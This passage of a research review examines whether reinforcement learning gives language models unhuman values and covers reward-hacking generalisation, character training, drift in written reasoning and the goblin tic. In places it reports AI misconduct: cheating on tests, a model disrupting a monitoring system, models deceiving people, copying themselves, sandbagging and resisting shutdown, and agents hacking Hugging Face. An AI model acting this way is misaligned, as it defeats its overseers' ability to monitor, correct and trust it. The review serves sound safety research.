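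Cheating spread to unfamiliar programming tasks and to a chess task in which the model could cheat against Stockfish, but almost nothing else changed. Both models scored about zero on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic experiment before and after training, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes disrupted a monitoring system, as it had before training. Conversations with the models and standard questions about their attitudes revealed no broader hostility.

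| Experiment | Type of training | Where the misbehaviour came from | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 2025 | Imitation | Example programs | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Reinforcement in real training environments | Documents or prompts described the cheats | Strong |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Reinforcement on contest problems | Documents or prompts described the cheats | Inconsistent |
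| Reinforcement alone, 2026 | Reinforcement in varied programming environments | The models discovered the cheats | Almost none |

### Why the results differ

Both models in the last experiment developed emergent misalignment when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on bad examples, so they were capable of it. Reinforcement can produce it too. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes work by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in which reinforcement with a language model as the grader caused more misalignment than imitating a matched set of samples. The model first needed a short warm-up to start the behaviour.

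The documents and prompts may matter because they present the cheats as examples of one thing, reward hacking, which human writing associates with bad AI systems. Learning to cheat would then be evidence that the Assistant was that sort of system. Without this association, replacing a test program might be only a programming trick. This explanation fits the persona theory, but Anthropic also found broad misalignment without documents, when only the prompt described the cheats. A prompt might create the same association, and no experiment has yet separated these possibilities.

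The variety of cheats is another difference, and researchers disagree about its effect. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model with only a few memorised cheats might come to see itself as a cheater, while one with many might learn a set of techniques without changing how it sees itself. Golechha and colleagues think instead that varied cheats would force a model to learn a general strategy of exploiting tests, which would be more likely to affect its character. The reinforcement-only result favours Yudelson and Ivanov's explanation, but Anthropic's environments were probably at least as varied and still produced misalignment.

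Claude may also have a more unified character than the open models do. Golechha and colleagues note that many open models have trouble even stating their own names. A model with a weak sense of who the Assistant is is less likely to generalize from "I did a bad thing" to "I am bad". If this is right, a strong character would help both bad and good lessons generalize.

Yudelson and Ivanov tested the persona theory more directly. Partway through training, they told the models that cheating was terrible and that they must never cheat, while still rewarding them for it. Someone who cheats despite a warning seems worse than someone who cheats without one, so the theory predicts more misalignment. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, but misalignment did not increase. This counts against the simplest form of the theory, though the models never mentioned the warning in their reasoning and may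 have learned to ignore it.

Negative results like these may be underreported. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post said that several earlier attempts to cause broad misalignment by rewarding cheating had failed and gone unpublished. Yudelson and Ivanov admit that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned.

Their models did become more likely to pursue reward when they could easily see how to earn it. As in the earlier test-rigging comparison, the models developed a related inclination along with the skill of cheating, but it was mostly confined to situations like those that had produced it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found a similar pattern in four environments with loopholes. Exploits carried over to other settings in limited ways, and in several cases they lasted longer when a model learned them through rewards rather than imitation.

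### Rewarding good behaviour

If rewards can spread bad character, they might also spread good character. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, published in June 2026 by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, reports a test of this at OpenAI. The team wrote scenarios for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, set in 12 fields including health, law and engineering. In one, a user needs a report on a laboratory experiment within 45 minutes but has lost the data. A good answer helps write an honest, incomplete report without inventing numbers.

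The researchers trained two copies of a model with the same amount of computation. One received only standard reinforcement learning, while the other spent 5% of its training on the new scenarios. The second copy did better on 44 of 53 tests not used in training, which covered areas including deception, reward hacking and health advice. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the second copy was significantly worse on 3.

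In a narrower version, the special 5% covered only health conversations, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40%. When the researchers kept the original mix of scenarios but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, none of the ten tests they checked improved significantly, so practice on such conversations alone did not explain the gains.

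A little of the improvement came from the trained model refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the other copy, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the comparison included only questions that both copies answered. The improvement also didn't reduce its skill in science, mathematics or programming, where it scored at least as high as the other copy.

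These results are good evidence that values from human text can survive modern reinforcement, at least when developers reward them directly. They also fit the idea that a reward changes a model's general character. However, OpenAI's alignment tests correlated only weakly with one another across models, at 0.107 on average. If each model had a single character, better in some models than in others, the tests should correlate more strongly. Part of what they measure must be specific to each situation.

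Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training. A prompt telling the model to give bad medical advice lowered the standard copy's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the specially trained copy's only from 0.455 to about 0.336. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered scores on one set of alignment questions by 0.07 for the specially trained model and by 0.46 for the comparison model. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement, so perhaps any long period of reinforcement makes a model's existing character harder to change.

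### When the reward is indifferent

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, uses a toy model to explore how the rich-get-richer dynamics mentioned earlier affect things that a reward ignores, such as the motive behind a correct answer. The model chooses among several behaviours, and training changes the propensity $\theta_i$ of behaviour $i$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

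where $p_i$ is its probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. Suppose behaviours A and B both earn the highest reward, $r$. The difference between their propensities is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} = (p_A - p_B)(r - \bar r)$$

If A starts out more common than B, the right-hand side is positive as long as any worse behaviour remains. A's lead over B therefore keeps growing, even though A earns no more reward per attempt, because the model tries A more often and so gets rewarded for it more often.

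Suppose a model solves a problem because it wants to help in 6% of its attempts, solves it because it wants a high score in 4%, and fails in the other 90%. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. Solving the equations gives the following results.

| Success rate | Share of successes that come from wishing to help |
|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 60% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 92% |

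If the starting numbers were swapped, the wish for a high score would reach 92% instead. Both models would perform identically in training but could behave very differently elsewhere. In practice, training uses a limited number of attempts, and Geodesic's simulations show that luck in the first few can decide which of two behaviours prevails when both start out equally common.

A behaviour that is rare at first can eventually become dominant if it earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always succeeds. If cheating is rare at first, the model initially learns to work honestly, but with enough further training it learns to cheat because cheating earns more. Human values learned in pretraining may therefore last when they don't affect the reward, but not when other behaviour consistently earns more.

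*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) produced a similar effect in a real but small language model. The researchers fine-tuned the model to respond as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The two sets of questions differed only in their labels. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers to A-questions. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A-questions and fell from 40% to zero on B-questions, although the researchers had never rewarded it for refusing them.

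In a variation, one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, and rewards again selected a whole character. A style of reasoning and an unrelated habit of refusing spread together because the starting model already linked them. This differs from the coupling that shard theory describes, because the reward selected an existing link rather than creating one. The researchers created that link deliberately, but human writing contains natural ones. Stories often associate relentless reasoning with ruthless machines, so rewarding a model for relentless reasoning might also make it somewhat more ruthless.

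### Whether strong reinforcement outgrows human characters

Some AI safety researchers accept that personas explain how today's assistants behave, but think strong reinforcement will eventually produce systems that personas don't explain. They first argue that human text contains no reasoning by anyone far more capable than the most capable people. Even in stories about superintelligent machines, humans wrote what the machines say.

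Suppose a model reasons about as well as an exceptional mathematician, with some attempts better than others. The parts of the network that portray people should contribute most to the ordinary attempts, which resemble human text. The best attempts are unlike anything a person has written, so they must depend more on new parts of the network. Rewards favour the best attempts and therefore strengthen these new parts. After many rounds, the Assistant's human character might have little influence on how the model thinks.

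A more capable model will face choices that no person has faced, and it will have to extend the Assistant's values to cover them. A person who became much wiser would do this through human feelings and ways of reflecting, while the model would use mechanisms that developed through rewards for mathematics and code. A network can learn to behave like a person without learning the way a person does, so it might extend the same values in a very different direction.

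Some evidence supports the earlier steps. Under strong reinforcement, models' written reasoning can become harder for people to read, which would be unexpected if rewards only selected among human characters. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They also cite contrary evidence from a study in which language models struggled to learn codes that were rare in pretraining text.

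All of this evidence concerns methods, and defenders of the persona theory mostly dispute the inference from methods to values. They argue that the new machinery makes a model better at finding proofs or fixing programs but has no aim of its own. Because developers reward the model for doing whatever users ask, they say, the skill can serve any purpose, like the shared planner in some versions of shard theory. This argument is convincing for skills such as algebra but less so for working out what a grader will reward, because the late o3 checkpoints acted on beliefs about the grader more than the early ones did.

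Defenders also point out that training changes a model gradually, so it never suddenly notices that it has become superintelligent and must guess what a superintelligence would want. Its existing motives influence each new stage of training, and developers can keep alternating technical training with training in good character. OpenAI's experiment shows that devoting 5% of training to character can currently have a large effect, but nobody knows whether 5% would still be enough after a hundred times as much technical training.

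Another reply is that people who greatly increased their own intelligence would also have no example to follow. That is true, but they would keep the inborn drives that shaped their values, while a language model has only what it learned. Some researchers hope that personas need to last only until AI systems of roughly human ability can help solve the problem for their successors, which would make the argument less urgent but would not answer it.

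### How to detect the change

Researchers could save checkpoints throughout one very long reinforcement run and test each of them to find out whether and when the model loses its human character. An obvious measure is the share of the model's internal features that did not exist after pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which under 1% of features were specific to the model after further training. But this share could rise without any change in values, since a model that learns new mathematics needs new concepts.

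A more informative test would measure how much the features learned from human text still control the model's behavior. At each checkpoint, researchers could strengthen or weaken the patterns that represent honesty or malice in human characters and see how much the model's choices change. They could also ask people to predict the model's decisions in unfamiliar dilemmas from a description of the Assistant's personality. If both the effect and the accuracy of the predictions fell steadily as reinforcement continued, something other than the persona would increasingly be determining the model's choices.

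Repeating the coin test could help identify what that was. The choices could include outcomes that no human character would care about, such as a higher number in a file that nobody will open. Geodesic proposes another experiment, in which developers give a model a harmless habit that the reward ignores, such as calling programming errors "goblins". They then track whether the habit survives training. If such habits usually faded during long training, human values that the reward ignored might fade too.

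Researchers would have to measure the model's methods at the same checkpoints, for instance by testing how well people can follow its reasoning. If the reasoning became unreadable halfway through the run but the Assistant's personality still predicted the model's choices just as well, that would be strong evidence for independence. If the predictions began to fail at about the point where the reasoning became unreadable, and this happened again in further runs with different tasks, that would be the best evidence so far for the coupling position.

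## What trained and deployed language models show

Most evidence about large language models comes from studying them after training. Psychologists have compared them with people on hundreds of tasks, and safety researchers have studied their written reasoning and their misbehaviour. Most of this work measures either how a model solves problems or what goals it pursues, and very little measures both.

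### Predicting what people do

A model that thinks like a person should be good at predicting what people do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested this with transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, containing nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a string of letters such as "seaplane" was a real word and another key if it was not. A model reads the transcript and assigns a probability to each response before seeing it. If it assigned 80% to the key the person pressed, its error is $-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.22, while at 50% the error is about 0.69.

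The researchers compared pretrained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models with versions that had been trained further. In almost every comparison, the further training made the predictions worse. They measured the change with Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. Psychologists usually call a $d$ of 0.2 small.

| Purpose of the later training | Average worsening (Cohen's $d$) |
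|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.11 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.14 |
| Processing images | 0.07 |

These effects are small but have grown. For instruction-following models, the gap was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same period the pretrained models got better at predicting people, so pretraining does not explain why the newer models are less human-like.

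Each comparison starts from the same pretrained model, so the results are good evidence that training history affects how a model responds. They are weaker evidence about which part of that history matters. Automatic rewards for correct answers are the least human part, but training models to follow instructions, which often uses human examples and preferences, had nearly as large an effect.

A model can respond less like people without responding strangely. The gaps were largest for tasks about language and reasoning, and Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers removes the shortcuts and biases that people rely on. A model that avoids a common fallacy will predict people worse, but its reasoning is logically ordinary. The researchers also considered whether the later models were more confident, and so worse at allowing for people's inconsistency. Greater confidence cannot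 fully explain the gaps, because the responses these models rated most likely were also wrong predictions more often.

The experiments included economic games, risky choices and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, so they measured values to some extent. Predictions got worse in every area. The same training moved models away from people in both their reasoning and their choices, as coupling predicts. But worse predictions don't show how the models differ from people. A model could predict people's moral choices badly because it was more consistent than they are, or because it gave weight to something they don't.

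Later training can also make a model more human-like if that is its purpose. Binz and others had earlier fine-tuned a model called Centaur on part of this collection. On new tasks, it predicted people's behavior better than it had before fine-tuning, with an average $d$ of 0.28. Telling models a participant's age, nationality and education helped much less, with effects on predictions between −0.02 and 0.02.

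### Strange written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of it is very odd. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". GPT-5's reasoning about a programming task includes the phrase "Ear illusions", soon followed by an ordinary remark about the final steps.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain why verifiable rewards allow this. Suppose a model receives a task $x$, writes some reasoning $z$ and gives an answer $y$. The probability that it gives the correct answer is

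$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

The reward depends only on this total, so nothing keeps the wording close to human language. Supervised fine-tuning keeps it close by training the model to reproduce reasoning that someone has already written. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift from human language has a limit under supervised fine-tuning but none under verifiable rewards.

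They also prove that limiting the drift limits the reward a model can earn, and conclude that developers may have to choose between readable reasoning and performance. This conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. They measure drift by comparing both a model's wording and its answers with people's. People sometimes answer incorrectly, so by this measure a model that was always right would have drifted infinitely far, even if it reasoned in plain English. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, is better evidence of a trade-off. A penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning easier to read but lowered performance. Even this habit is not clearly unhuman, since bilingual people often switch languages.

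Sullivan and Koller then trained three small models on school mathematics problems, using rewards in some runs and example solutions in others. They measured readability by having other models predict a model's answer from part of its reasoning, without seeing the question.

| Model | Correct before training | Correct after rewards | Readability after rewards compared with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
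| Llama | 8% | 23% | Lower |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | Lower |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | About the same |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, while Llama and Gemma had to learn almost from nothing. Sullivan and Koller infer that wording drifts when rewards force a model to discover new ways of reasoning, but not when they bring out an existing skill. Three models are too few to establish this, especially as Qwen differs from the others in many ways. The drift also went in different directions in copies of Llama that differed only in their random seeds. These copies were worse at following one another's reasoning after learning from rewards than after learning from examples. An unusual training history may therefore make a model's wording strange without determining how it becomes strange.

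Researchers disagree about how typical o3 is. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, one commenter pointed out that more capable models from several other companies reason in something close to ordinary English. A researcher who had studied o3 replied that those companies might have trained the reasoning to be readable, in which case its readability would not show what rewards do by themselves. The first commenter objected that this reply could explain any observation, whether the reasoning was readable or not. The objection is fair, and it is a good reason to prefer controlled experiments like Sullivan and Koller's, although their models are tiny by current standards.

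The researcher added that o3's repeated strings of words seemed to come mostly from its later safety training. Before that training, words had already changed their meanings, but the text was less degenerate. One participant compared this earlier reasoning to notes that someone types on a phone and nobody else can read. If they are both right, some of what looks alien in o3 is closer to private shorthand, and the repeated strings, the strangest part, did not come mostly from rewards for solving problems.

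Strange wording doesn't have to mean a strange method, either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had hardly any effect on answers to mathematics questions, and odd words might be among those steps. A model could also write clear English while doing something quite different internally. Sullivan and Koller checked that their models were using what they wrote, but nobody has made the same check for every strange phrase in o3's reasoning.

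### Choosing what to learn

Most tests give a model a goal, which makes it hard to see what the model would choose to pursue. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own goals in a game about learning to brew six potions, which 175 people had played earlier. On each of 144 turns, a player picked a potion, guessed which two or four ingredients it needed and in what order, and found out whether the recipe was right. Players then took a test on all the potions. They did not know about it beforehand and earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so any effort to learn them came largely from curiosity.

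Five models played a text version of the game 50 times each. The table gives averages. A "cycle" means working through all six potions in a consistent order. "Orderly guesses" counts how often a player tried ingredients systematically by their position on the screen or in the list.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct while learning | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
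| Correct on the test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Chose the same potion again | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Cycles | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Orderly guesses | 13.4 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

GPT-5 usually found one recipe and brewed it for the rest of the game, so it did very well until it was tested on the other potions. People gave up easy successes to learn something new. GPT-5 and people seem to have been pursuing different things, and prompting GPT-5 to reason step by step did not remove the difference. With that prompt, it succeeded on 99% of turns and chose the same potion again 98% of the time. However, GPT-5 may have understood the instructions as a request to succeed as often as possible, and a person who understood them that way might also have stuck to one potion.

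Claude's results are harder to interpret as a preference. In every run, it most often chose whichever potion was listed first, and it hardly ever brewed one correctly. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the same rules, its success rate rose from 7% to 45%. Confusion about the task probably explains part of its unusual behaviour.

Unusually, this study measured both method and goals. Gemini repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did, and it completed a similar number of cycles. But it made far fewer orderly guesses, perhaps partly because it needed fewer attempts. Gemini combined fairly human goals with a less human method, as the independence position allows. However, the study cannot test whether method and goals are correlated, because no model guessed in a clearly human way and could serve as a comparison.

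A model can be good at predicting human choices without having human goals, so doing well on the prediction tests does not show that it has them. Centaur was trained to predict people's responses in experiments, and it did so better than its pretrained version, even on new tasks. But when it had to choose potions for itself, it did not choose as people do.

### Honesty against kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured how models balance honesty and kindness. In their scenario, a friend has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks for an opinion. The models had to choose among eight replies, which were four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both honest and kind often say something indirect, such as "not amazing".

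The researchers fitted a formula that psychologists had developed for human politeness. The probability of saying $u$ when the true opinion is $s$ is proportional to

$$\exp\big(\alpha\,[\,\omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u,s) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)\,]\big)$$

$U_{\text{inf}}$ is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will work out the true opinion, and $U_{\text{soc}}$ is how favorable an opinion the listener will infer, on average. $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be seen to have. The weights $\omega$ set how much each term counts, and $\alpha$ sets how reliably the speaker picks the best reply.

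An invented example shows how word choices reveal the weights. Suppose that a listener who hears "terrible" would give one star a probability of 80% and expect 1.2 stars on average, while "not amazing" would lead to 30% and 2.4 stars. With appearances left out and $\alpha$ set to 3, a speaker choosing between the two who puts a weight of 0.8 on information and 0.2 on kindness says "terrible" 84% of the time. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, that falls to 27%. Murthy and colleagues did the reverse and inferred these weights from a model's replies.

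Researchers trained two instruction-following models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, with every combination of two sets of feedback and two training algorithms, making eight training runs in total. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Feedback that emphasised truthfulness pushed both models toward information, and feedback that emphasised harmlessness pushed them toward kindness. But the starting model mattered more than the feedback, and Qwen generally still favoured information more than Llama did, whichever feedback it received.

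This fits the finding from coloured mazes that early preferences often survive later rewards. It does not isolate the influence of human text, because both models had already gone through their developers' later training, which could have caused the differences between them.

The researchers estimated the balance between kindness and honesty that a speaker wanted to project, on a scale from 0 for kindness to 1 for honesty. Across three companies, models that reasoned before answering scored 0.21 to 0.23 higher than models that did not. The difference in values accompanied a difference in method, as coupling predicts, but some of the pairs were different models with different training, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

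The models held familiar values in unusual proportions. When told to be informative or kind, they changed the weight they gave each value in sensible directions, but by more than people do. The test could hardly have detected unfamiliar values, since every available reply was an ordinary remark about a cake. In some versions of the question, models also had to say what another speaker would say, so they could answer correctly by predicting a person, without revealing anything about their own values.

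### Where the goblins came from

A habit that nobody tried to produce is a better place to look for an unplanned preference. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to one part of the models' training.

Users could select a personality called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for a playful, enthusiastic style. When its researchers compared different answers to the same tasks, they found that in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward unintentionally gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

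The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers. OpenAI had also reused some of the models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the habit could also spread that way. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures even more than GPT-5.4 had. Its training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too.

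Few cases connect a strange trait to its training history so clearly. The reward strengthened a trait that merely accompanied what OpenAI wanted, much as shard theory would predict, and the trait spread to situations where the reward had never applied. The creatures came from human writing, but a model brought them up unhumanly often, in conversations where few people would have thought of them.

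The evidence so far supports calling the fondness for goblins a habit of style rather than a value. It lasted and influenced the choice of words, which satisfies part of the definition of a value. But a value also has to steer toward an outcome, as the model that turned conversations toward weddings did. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a model gave a worse answer or took extra steps to mention a goblin.

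Researchers could test this further by letting a model choose between tasks, some of which offered a natural chance to mention a goblin, and seeing whether it accepted a harder task to get that chance. They could also forbid the word and see whether the model found other ways to bring in the same creature, since a mere tic should disappear when its usual trigger does.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before these changes, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex. Developers can evidently remove an unwanted habit once they know its cause, but this one was unusually easy to notice and still lasted through several models before OpenAI found the cause.

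### Whether misconduct reveals strange drives

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce much stranger things than goblins. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who had children but gave them many separate drives, such as a taste for certain foods and a desire for sex, rather than a simple desire to have as many children as possible. When people later invented ice cream and contraception, they could satisfy these drives in ways that did not help them reproduce. Yudkowsky and Soares think rewards will leave an AI with a similarly complicated mix of drives, and that new technology will reveal how strange they are. They argue that with so many drives, at least one will probably be open-ended, so that the AI could always satisfy it slightly better with more matter and energy.

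In November 2025, Carlsmith replied that the misconduct seen so far did not look like this. Models had deceived people, tried to copy themselves to other computers, deliberately done badly on tests and resisted being shut down. They did so mostly to be helpful, prevent harm or finish a task, or because they had slipped into a recognisable character. Some may have come to want power or survival for its own sake, but these are familiar motives too. Carlsmith knew of no especially worrying case in which a model had gone rogue to pursue a goal that seemed alien, though he warned that this could change fast.

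He also thinks pessimists often use evidence selectively. If a model's bizarre behaviour in an unfamiliar situation is evidence of alien drives, then sensible behaviour in such situations should be evidence against them. Such sensible behaviour is common but attracts less attention.

The 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is harder to classify. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that the agents kept to one boundary, against manipulating people, while violating the spirit of other values they had learned. Most people who refused on principle to trick an employee would also see something wrong with breaking into the employer's computers. The agents may therefore have had familiar values that applied to an unusual range of situations.

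Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks developers should expect problems of this kind. Machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, so in his view they cannot assume that it will follow human principles or extend them to new cases as people would. His claim is more cautious than Yudkowsky and Soares's. An unhuman history removes one reason to expect human values, but it does not by itself make strange values likely.

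Carlsmith concedes that AI motives may turn out to be quite alien once people understand them. He bases this partly on models' odd written reasoning in research by Apollo and OpenAI, which gave him the impression of a strange mind. But that reasoning is more direct evidence of an unusual style of thought than of unusual aims. To infer unusual aims from an unusual style of thought, he needs something like the coupling argument.

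### Strange motives that might be safe

Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about what would follow if AI motives were alien. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI has an unhuman value, but it is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation where a lie would let it do serious damage. Two honest people may also disagree about far-fetched cases, and others can still trust both in ordinary life.

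How much error in an AI's motives is tolerable depends on the role they play. Carlsmith compares recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with creating the most catlike image possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat will usually do for the first task, but it may give a bizarre result in the second, because searching for an extreme turns up cases where the concept is wrong. An AI that reshaped the world to maximise one of its values would be doing something like creating the most catlike image. Following a rule against lying is more like recognising a cat, since the AI only has to identify lies and avoid them. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, rather than AIs that people would have to trust to optimise the whole future.

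Such rules can fail even if the concepts in them are perfectly human. An AI with an ambitious long-term goal might look for a harmful plan that involves no lies, or it might care about honesty but care about the goal more. Carlsmith accepts that both problems are serious, but they arise from ambition and would remain even if the AI's motives were more like ours.

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Today's models rarely face such situations, so honesty and schmonesty usually produce the same behaviour. On this view, the good behaviour of current models is weak evidence about their successors.

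Carlsmith answers that the change need not be so abrupt. Developers could make an AI more capable while it had no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more important work. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real tasks, so that a dangerous opportunity would resemble situations it already knew. These precautions would reduce the gap if developers took them and could judge the AI's work accurately. Carlsmith still calls relying on alien motives in a superintelligence extremely dangerous.

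Studying current models can settle only part of this dispute. It can show how reliably good behaviour extends to moderately new situations, such as an unfamiliar programming task. But both sides expect today's models to behave reasonably well most of the time, so more examples of this should not change either side's mind much. A better test would increase the difference between training and test situations step by step. If misbehaviour became more frequent and harder to explain in human terms as the difference grew, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

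### How developers change what can be seen

Released models are also a biased sample. Developers choose which versions to release, and they try to train away behaviour customers would dislike. They are more likely to correct strange aims than strange methods, because an odd method that gets the right answer is often worth keeping. This could hide a correlation between strange methods and strange aims that training had produced.

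In the invented population of 100 systems from the start of this report, 25 of the 50 systems with unhuman methods had unhuman values, compared with 10 of the 50 with human methods. If developers found and corrected 80% of the unhuman values in each group but left the methods alone, 5 systems in the first group and 2 in the second would still have unhuman values. Someone who compared a few dozen released models would probably see no difference between the groups, even though training had produced a strong one before the corrections.

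Reading a model's written reasoning used to avoid some of this polishing. Pachocki explains that OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide its intentions there. But written reasoning is becoming less reliable, because models now mix it with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise, and newer models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. If a company's next model reasons in clearer English, its method may have become more human, or training may only have tidied the text.

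People are also better at noticing goals they have names for. OpenAI could count mentions of goblins because there is a word for them. If a model preferred some pattern that no human language describes, its choices might look like random errors or an unexplained bias toward the first item in a list. Reports of misconduct would then mostly describe recognisable motives, even if stranger ones were common. There is also an opposite bias, because people share the weirdest transcripts and ignore thousands of dull ones. One participant in the discussion of o3 suspected that the published examples were one-in-a-thousand oddities, but withdrew the claim after others cited counts showing that the word "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text.
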